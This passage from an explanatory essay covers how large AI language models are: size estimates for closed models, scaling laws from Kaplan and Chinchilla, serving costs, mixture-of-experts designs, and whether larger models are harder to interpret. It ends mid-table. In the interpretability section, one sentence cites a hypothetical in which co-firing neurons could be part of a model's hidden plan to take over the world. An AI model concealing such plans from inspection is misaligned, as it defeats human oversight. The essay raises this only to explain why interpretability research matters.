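Total parameters predict factual recall better than active ones. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revised paper, total size accounts for 67% of the variation in scores and active size for 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those not used for a given token. The true gap may be smaller, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that in the original data, the typical error in predicting size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

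The second is that newer models don't recall more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, recall scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points. Benjamin and Lawrence retested the recall result on the original data, adjusting for developer and model family and scoring with and without the floor, and found the same result each time.

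Li presented this as a refutation of the "densing law", an earlier claim that the parameters needed for a given level of performance halve about every three and a half months. Benjamin and Lawrence objected that the claim was never about factual recall. On their narrower reading, developers can now fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but not more obscure facts. That is why a test of facts measures size better than a test of reasoning, on which a small new model can match a large old one. It also means that a model with more total parameters generally has more stored knowledge to account for.

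### How to treat a published figure

Occasionally a developer gives a figure that outsiders can compare with their estimates. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told investors that its forthcoming Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each earlier model, while Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. For the later Grok 4.20, gentic.news' *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender* (2026) reports a figure of about 500 billion from Musk, and Li's estimate is 689 billion. All three estimates are within a factor of two of Musk's figures, which is encouraging, though nobody outside xAI can check those figures.

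GPT-4o's size is harder to estimate. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and measured how often they supplied the next word. Larger models memorize more of these texts, so comparing GPT-4o with models of known size gives a minimum for its size. That minimum is 111 billion parameters, which is compatible with Erdil's range. Li's revised line gives about 390 billion for GPT-4o's score, which is also compatible. But the same line puts GPT-4 at only about 620 billion, which would make GPT-4o more than half its size instead of an eighth. The drop in model sizes after GPT-4 would then be much smaller than Erdil thought. GPT-4o may have had longer training or a smaller share of active parameters, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

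All 16 mixture-of-experts models with published sizes were at least as large as the minimums Nikolić estimated for them, but a minimum can be far below the actual size. For one model with a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion. Claude Opus 4.6, whose minimum is 433 billion, could therefore be much larger than that.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Thompson cites Erdil's 200 billion as independent support for an estimate of o1, but Erdil was writing about a different OpenAI model. Thompson also counted Li's 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 as a match for an estimate of about 5 trillion, but Li has since cut the 5.3 trillion to 1.6 trillion. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article on the model's launch, listed 1.7 trillion parameters for Grok 4, little more than half the figure Musk later gave.

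A parameter figure for a closed model is useful only if it comes with its source, its range and whether it refers to total or active parameters. Anyone can verify a count from downloadable weights, while an executive's remark is weaker evidence. An outside estimate gives an order of magnitude at best. Published estimates for GPT-5.5 suggest trillions of total parameters, but they don't rule out several hundred billion.

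Determining which of two models is larger is easier than estimating the size of either. Among 19 dense models of known size, Nikolić's test was right in about nine out of ten of the cases where it named a larger model. Researchers studying how interpretability changes with size can use such rankings for closed models, but they need open-weight models to measure how much it changes.

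## Why developers add parameters, and what holds size down

Developers have to choose a model's size before training it, and the largest models cost too much to train twice. A larger model predicts text better, but each extra parameter adds computation during training and every time someone uses the model. On a fixed budget, a larger model also has to train on less text. Most of what developers know about this trade-off comes from scaling laws, which researchers fit to many small models and then extrapolate to large ones.

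### The first scaling laws

A scaling law for language models usually predicts loss, a measure of prediction error. To compute it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, calculate the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30. At 20%, the loss would be 1.61.

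Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. When training text was plentiful, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by 0.95 throughout the range tested, and each doubling of the amount of training text multiplied it by 0.94. A model's shape mattered much less than its size, since changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold at a fixed parameter count had only a slight effect. The curves had not begun to level off at the upper end of the range, which gave developers a good reason to build larger models.

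The study also examined how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens a developer can train on. Because larger models learned more from each token, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large models and stop long before the loss stops falling. In their fit, the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

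This result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). By 2022, developers were training most of the largest dense models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about that many tokens.

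### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion from over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best size for a given amount of compute in three ways. They trained models of each size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, tried many sizes at each, and found the bottom of the U-shaped curve of loss against size. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

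loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. By the three methods' estimates, the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46. Model size and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

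In practice, this comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter. Compute is then 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters, so

best size ≈ √(training compute / 120)

At 20 training tokens per parameter, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters, and 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. With the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, the same rule gives 51 billion parameters instead of GPT-3's actual 175 billion.

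DeepMind tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as much. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. It also answered more trivia questions correctly from memory, 67.0% against 52.8% on one test. Larger models generally recall more facts, but Chinchilla was trained on far more text than Gopher.

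Besides changing the model's size and text, Hoffmann and colleagues used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which may explain part of the gain. They could also afford only one such comparison at large scale. Still, a model a quarter of Gopher's size scored higher on nearly every test, which is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget.

### Why the two studies disagreed

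Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the short runs ended before the rate had come down. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in over 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the Kaplan method and then corrected it step by step. The table shows how the exponent relating the best model size to compute changed on one of their two datasets.

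| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate to each model size instead | 0.50 |

Most of the disagreement came from errors that affected small models more than large ones, and the learning-rate schedule made little difference. The last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for roughly 10% of the compute in the larger models and 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understated the compute that small models used. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run. Small models needed extra text to get past it, so at low budgets the best choice appeared to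 be a very small model trained on a lot of text. At higher budgets this problem disappeared, and the best size appeared to rise sharply.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives a simpler explanation. It attributes most of the gap to leaving the vocabulary and position tables out of the parameter count while studying small models, where the tables are a large share of the total. When the researchers applied the Chinchilla formula to the earlier study's range of sizes without counting the tables, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without.

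The two explanations differ on how much counting mattered, partly because they start from different numbers. Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent of 0.88, while the other explanation starts from the published 0.73, which includes a correction for batch size. According to both explanations, distortions in small models skewed the trend line. GPT-3 was over 100 times as large as the largest model used to fit that line, so a modest error in the exponent led to a large error in its size.

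### How well the rule has held up

Chinchilla's own numbers needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead researchers confirmed, and rounding in the published constants had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

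loss = 1.82 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2,085 / tokens^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter. It also shows what was wrong with Gopher. Of Gopher's predicted loss of 2.00, limited size contributes 0.05 and limited text 0.13. For Chinchilla the two contributions are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each, and the total is 1.97.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from those they calculated from the models' layers and widths. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed at about 20 with either set. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, both in the Chinchilla data and in a later collection of training runs. It also found that the avoidable part of the loss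 is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in their analysis that extra text helped larger models more. The formula misses this because it adds separate terms for size and text, which implies that extra text lowers loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which cut the average error in extrapolation by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the compute of the largest current models, the two formulas can imply numbers of tokens per parameter that differ 100-fold. The new formula was closer to measured results, but the largest model in these tests had only 25 billion parameters, so the best ratio for a model with trillions is still uncertain.

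Missing the best model size by a moderate amount wastes little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the method based on U-shaped curves, which Meta, DeepSeek and many others have used. Researchers fit a symmetrical parabola to each curve, but the real curves are often lopsided and the models tested aren't always centred on the best size. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%, and so underestimated the best model size by more than a third. This mistake would waste about $1.4 million, or 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with another reason to prefer a smaller model can therefore train one without wasting much compute.

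### What heavy use does to the best size

The usual reason is the cost of serving. The rule of 20 minimises loss for a fixed training budget and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it is optimal only for that purpose. A model in use performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens + 2 × active parameters × tokens served

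Adding parameters increases the compute needed both to train a model and to run it, while adding training text increases only the training compute. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text until it matches a larger one.

By the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens, and a 20-billion-parameter model would match it after 16.2 trillion. The table gives each model's total compute in units of 10²³ FLOP.

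| Parameters | Training tokens | Training alone | With 1 trillion tokens served | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 78 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59 |

The 70-billion model needs the least total compute until people have used it for about 2.5 trillion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, or about 14 billion a day for two years, the 35-billion model needs 26% less total compute than the 70-billion model. At 100 trillion, the 20-billion model needs the least of the three. But by this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters would never match Chinchilla, however much text its developers trained it on.

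Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, made the same kind of calculation with Chinchilla's original constants. They found that replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion one would save 17% of lifetime compute at 2 trillion tokens served, and replacing a 30-billion model with a 13.6-billion one would save 28% at 10 trillion.

They also trained 47 small models to check whether the loss keeps falling during very long training. It did, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict. A 20-billion-parameter model would therefore probably need even more than 16.2 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla.

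Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Sardana and colleagues report how much text Meta used to train its Llama models, and The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* gives the amount for Kimi K2.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
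| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 673 |

Meta kept its 70-billion-parameter model the same size from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but trained it on 7.5 times as much text. The last two rows are mixture-of-experts models, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers fitted to dense models, applies to them only loosely. Even so, if DeepSeek had used V4-Pro's training compute to train a dense model by that rule, the model would have had about 280 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as V4-Pro uses for each token.

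### Other ways to spend compute

According to Erdil, the leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024 mainly because use grew suddenly after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and because developers switched from the older scaling law to Chinchilla's. He also pointed to techniques that let developers put more compute into a model, or get more out of it, without adding parameters.

One way to hold size down is distillation, in which developers train a small model to match a large one. In a simple version, the large model writes text and the small model trains on it. In another, the small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the next token alone. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, though neither company had confirmed it. Someone still has to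 train the large model, but the model people use may be much smaller than the largest one its developer has built.

Long written reasoning makes small models more attractive, because it multiplies the number of tokens served. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, 1 trillion visible tokens become 11 trillion served. In the Chinchilla example, that is enough to make the 35-billion model cheaper than the 70-billion one. Speed also matters more, since users have to wait for the reasoning. However, Erdil expected larger models to gain more from a growing budget for reasoning, because a small model may stop reasoning coherently in a long text or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem.

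Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model, lets developers use more compute per token instead of adding tokens or parameters. Suppose a model with 1 trillion active parameters generates text to train one with 50 billion. Generating a token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, while training on it takes 3 × 10¹¹. Generating the text therefore takes nearly seven times as much compute as training on it, without making the new model any larger.

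Developers can also use more compute for post-training, the stage when they train a model on tasks such as coding after it has learned to predict text. Moonshot used significantly more compute at this stage to turn Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Smaller models still have weaknesses. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. At its release, it was the best or second-best open-weight model on most tests of coding and of multi-step tasks with software tools. It did much worse on advanced science problems and factual accuracy. The weakness on facts may reflect its size, if knowledge depends on total parameter count, but the model's training text could also be responsible.

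### Adding parameters without adding cost per token

Mixture-of-experts designs let developers have more parameters without a matching increase in the cost of each token. Jiguo Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives an approximation for the active parameters:

active ≈ always-used parameters + (experts used / all experts) × parameters in the experts

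The always-used part includes attention and any shared experts, which process every token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts in each layer, or one in 56. With 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, the formula implies that about 55 billion parameters are always in use and the selected experts add about 49 billion. Doubling the number of experts while still using 16 would bring the total to about 5.5 trillion but barely change the active count. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take 27 times as much compute per token as Kimi K3.

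The extra experts improve predictions, even though most of them are not used for any one token. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's earlier model, reports that the team consistently lowered the loss by adding experts at fixed compute. Moonshot therefore put 384 experts in each layer of Kimi K2, compared with 256 in DeepSeek V3, and kept the number used per token at eight. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* that the newer model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but this figure also includes gains from other changes to the design and the training data.

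Adding experts has some theoretical support. In *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that a network using a fixed number of experts per input can approximate any continuous function within set bounds, provided it has enough experts in total. With more experts, the router can divide the possible inputs into smaller regions, each handled separately. However, each expert in the proof outputs only a constant, so the result doesn't show how many experts a language model needs.

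Memory is the most obvious limit. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, while a dense model with the same number of active parameters would take up 104 gigabytes. No single chip holds all of Kimi K3, so developers spread the experts over many chips, and each token's data has to travel to the chips with its chosen experts and back.

This traffic can take longer than the arithmetic. The delay also depends on how evenly the router spreads the tokens. If it sends many tokens to the same expert, the other chips wait for the busy one. An expert that the router rarely picks also learns little during training. Developers therefore push the router towards even use, which can conflict with letting experts specialise. DeepSeek limited the number of chips that each token could reach in its V2 model, while Moonshot reduced the amount of data sent. Experts conventionally receive a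 token's full row of numbers, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that those in Kimi K3 receive a compressed version, which made it practical to use 896 of them.

A shortage of text can also limit model size. One public collection of web pages contains 280 trillion tokens, but its standard quality filter keeps only 2.4% of them, or 6.7 trillion. DeepSeek V4-Pro's training text was nearly five times as long as the filtered text. Developers can add other sources or repeat some of the text, but repetition hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

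*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with equal active parameters and equal training length, varying how often the training text was repeated. Small dense models could be trained on the same text up to eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse at four repeats, and at 32 they were worse than dense models they would otherwise have outperformed. The harm depended on total parameters, not active ones. A likely cause is that the router's choices settle early in training, so each expert is repeatedly trained on the same small share of the text and memorises it.

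Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem. With enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models stayed ahead even after 64 repeats, but nothing fully made up for the missing text. The largest model in these experiments had 8.5 billion total parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test with trillions. If the pattern holds at that size, developers who keep adding experts will need more fresh text, even though the compute per token stays the same.

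### Forecasts of model size

Erdil expected the leading models to stop shrinking for several reasons. The switch to Chinchilla's law could happen only once, and he doubted that use would jump so suddenly again. Better chips would also make larger models cheaper to serve. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would be larger than GPT-4, and he expected these models in the first half of 2025.

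Disclosed sizes don't show whether this forecast was right. No open-weight model passed GPT-4's supposed size until Kimi K3, a year later than Erdil expected the leading models to pass it. Grok 3 and Grok 4 would be larger than GPT-4 if Elon Musk's figures are right. But the forecast was mainly about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and outside estimates of their sizes are too rough to test it.

His 60% forecast, of less than tenfold growth in the three years after that generation, runs until about the middle of 2028. Tenfold growth over three years is 2.15-fold a year. The largest open-weight models had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and 2.8 trillion in November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year, almost exactly the tenfold rate, but it will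 have fallen to 1.7-fold by July 2027 if nobody releases a larger open model before then.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar figure. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued and developers followed the rule, the best model size would grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year, and would be more than ten times larger within three years. In practice, heavy use and long reasoning favour fewer active parameters than the rule gives, while mixture-of-experts designs allow more parameters in total.

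Erdil considered a model with 100 trillion parameters. He thought 2024 hardware could serve it at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. He guessed that most customers would get better results for their money from a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so each token from the larger model would have to be worth about 300 times as much to justify its price.

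## The argument that larger models are harder to interpret

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) refers to a "prevailing expectation" that larger models are harder to interpret. The reasons people give for it fit together into one argument:

1. A larger model has more parts, and more interactions among them.
2. The parts do not each carry one meaning.
3. An explanation of what a model does must account for the parts that mattered.
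4. The work this takes grows faster than the tools improve.
5. So, for the same effort, explanations of larger models are less complete.

The argument applies to describing a model's mechanisms and to using those mechanisms to explain individual answers. It has little bearing on audits that compare a model's decisions without examining its internals.

### Who holds the premises

Premise 1 is mostly arithmetic. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) points out that a transformer with 70 billion parameters has thousands of attention heads, each of which matches queries with keys in its own way. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 1.6 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. GPT-3 has about 110 times as many parameters and 4.7 million such neurons, 15 times as many, so the number of pairs of neurons is about 240 times as large. In Kimi K3, the router can pick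 16 of a layer's 896 experts in about 7 × 10³³ ways. Most of these pairs and combinations probably never matter, so the counts give only an upper limit on the work of interpreting a model.

The best-known evidence for premise 2 is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In language models, they usually attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. According to Guide Labs, which trains models to be interpretable, researchers expect the problem to get worse as larger models pack more features into the same space. But larger models usually have more dimensions too, so it will get worse only if the number of features grows faster than the number of dimensions.

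Researchers disagree about premise 3 because they want explanations for different purposes. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he described interpretability as one useful tool among many, and a tool can be useful without explaining everything. But Nanda also worries about what a partial explanation would miss. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects. When it fires together with a neuron for socks, it could be part of a plan to take over the world, and studying either neuron alone wouldn't reveal this.

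Barez, Wu and colleagues come closest to premise 4 in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. This differs slightly from premise 4. If people could explain 10 of one model's 20 skills, and then 20 of its successor's 40, the gap would double, but people could still explain half of the model's skills.

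Premise 4 also mixes two comparisons. The first is between a small model and a large one studied at the same time. Researchers can use the same tools on both, so the large model is harder to interpret if the work grows with size. The second is between successive generations of large models. The speed at which tools improve matters only for the further claim that people understand each new generation less well than they understood the last.

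### A huge table and a small hash function

Suppose a bank decides on loans using a table with one row for every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. The table has 1,048,576 rows. Ten more questions would make it 1,024 times as large, but the explanation of a decision would hardly change. The clerk found the row with the applicant's answers, and that row is marked "refuse". The larger table has more parts, but they don't interact, and each decision depends on only one of them.

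*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about nearest-neighbour models, which find the most similar past case and copy its label. The procedure is clear, however many cases the model stores. The same work notes that a person could not work out a decision in their head if the model had a very large number of rules, even simple ones. Someone could therefore explain every decision the bank's table makes without being able to predict the next one from memory. To find out whether one of the 30 answers ever changed the outcome, an auditor would have to compare 537 million pairs of rows, which a computer could do without any insight into lending.

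Language models resemble such a table in part. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison (2024) quotes, blames the size of current models on training that makes them memorise the internet. Total parameter count predicts how many obscure facts a model can recall, so some of the growth since 2020 has probably gone into storing facts. If a model kept each fact in its own row, this growth would not make any single answer harder to explain. But each fact depends on many parameters, which are also used for other facts. The argument fails for the table because each of the table's parts has one meaning, so it fails for a language model only to the extent that each of the model's parts also has one meaning.

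A hash function is small but hard to interpret. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any text into a string of 256 bits. The program fits on a page and uses 72 fixed constants. For each block of text, it repeats a short series of additions, shifts and logical operations 64 times. Changing one letter of the text changes about half the output bits. Anyone can read the program and check each step, but no known explanation of the first output bit for "Paris" is shorter than the calculation itself.

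A mechanism can be small and fully known and still have no short explanation for any one output. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to have this property, whereas training rewards a language model for picking up regularities in text, so most of what a model does is probably easier to summarise. Karpathy's example of memorisation is that models can recite the SHA hashes of common numbers. They recall these as if from a table, but to give the hash of a new number, a model would have to carry out the whole calculation.

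### Standards that every language model fails

Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could step through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Every language model fails it, so further growth does not change the result. At one operation a second, a model with a million parameters would take 23 days per token. In an eight-hour day, a person working at that speed could produce one token from a model with about 14,000 parameters. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but only within several orders of magnitude. Lipton also observes that long lists of rules, deep decision trees and linear models with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

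For the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, explaining a network means deducing its accuracy from its parameters instead of measuring it on sample inputs. This standard lets computers do the arithmetic, but it is also hard to meet. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

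One network has 10 parameters, takes two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers divided its inputs into six regions. Within each region, the output depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four of them, comparing the two weights is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, and the mismatch accounts for the errors. The facts the researchers had to check come to about 40 bits of information. ARC thinks training plausibly had to determine about that much information to produce the network, so it counts the explanation as complete.

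Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters and three input numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work, and they believe they more or less understand the network. They have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out that 5 of its 16 neurons mostly keep track of the largest number so far, with or without some recent inputs. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. The researchers could build a better network for the task by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it.

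The larger networks in this series were harder to interpret, as the argument predicts. But the task also grew, from two numbers to ten, so the difficulty may come from the task. And if 432 parameters are too many, this standard, like Lipton's, can't distinguish GPT-2 XL from Kimi K3. The argument applies to the growth of language models only if it is about partial explanations, which can be more or less complete.

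### Size or capability

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Meta trained the later model on far more text. Premise 1 gives no reason to expect one to be harder to explain than the other. If researchers did find Llama 3 harder, it would probably be because it had learned more. Most informal impressions of difficulty come from comparing models that differ in both size and training.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares sparse and dense models of roughly equal capability, measured by prediction error. The researchers made the sparse models by forcing most of the weights to zero during training. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could carry out a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones. Models that predict text about equally well can therefore differ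 greatly in how much there is to explain.

The team also made the sparse models larger by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, and both capability and interpretability improved. This result is consistent with premise 1 if "parts" means the connections a model actually uses (its nonzero weights), but goes against it if "parts" means everything in the model.

Training also affects premise 2. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of the weights in dense models.

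In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs separated the effect of model size from that of training text. They trained families of models with an extra module just before the output. The module splits each token's row of numbers into three parts: one from a library of over 33,000 concepts with human labels, one from concepts the model discovers itself, and a remainder. They scored how accurately a model detects the labelled concepts, how separate these are from the discovered ones, how much of the prediction passes through the module, and how well each concept's effect on the output matches its label.

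All four scores improved with training compute. Detection and separation depended mainly on the number of parameters, while the match with human labels depended mainly on the amount of training text. In these models, greater size made some aspects of interpretation easier. The trend may be exaggerated, because the library is the same size in every model and so takes up a larger share of the smallest ones.

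Extrapolating the trend is also risky. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 1.55 on separation, where lower is better. That was better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on compute alone, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which had fitted the small models more closely. Guide Labs also trained these models to do well on properties like the ones it measured. The results show that size need not make a model harder to interpret, but they are weak evidence about models trained only to predict text.

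### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the mechanisms inside neural networks, suggested that difficulty rises and then falls as models improve. Evan Hubinger described the idea in the 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. In this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat better models are confusing because they cannot express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

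Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier image model. InceptionV1 is more capable but has only about a tenth as many parameters. The conjecture is therefore about capability, and even if it is right, it doesn't follow that adding parameters makes a model easier to interpret.

He also thought a full explanation was possible with enough effort. He compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and said the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He in effect accepted premises 1 and 3, but saw the size of the job as a difficulty rather than a barrier.

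Olah later wrote, in a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the conjecture, that people shouldn't take his graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He still saw a pattern among image models, though only from informal observation. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it goes straight from input to output, and very hard to understand with one layer in between. Large networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier than that, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

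He no longer thought that muddled concepts were the only possible cause. The models that were harder to interpret might have memorised quirks of their training data, or have more superposition than the later models. The pattern might also be limited to vision models. He suspected several causes, but thought superposition was the main cause in language models.

Nanda doubted that the pattern exists in language. In an exchange the post quotes, he said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". The post's author replied that one-layer transformers could be the clear, simple models at the start of the curve, and that current models were still in the confusing stretch. This would reconcile the two views, but it makes the conjecture hard to test, because any large model that people find confusing can count as not yet good enough.

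Image models allow a more direct test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares nine of them by asking people to judge which images would activate a given unit. Neither model size nor the amount of training data made a difference. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest seemed slightly harder. On this evidence, any improvement Olah saw up to InceptionV1 did not continue, but models did not become steadily harder to interpret as they grew either.

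### What would settle premises 2 to 4

All three tests need a family of models that differ only in size, with the same design and training text.

| Premise | What to measure | Result in its favour | Result against it |
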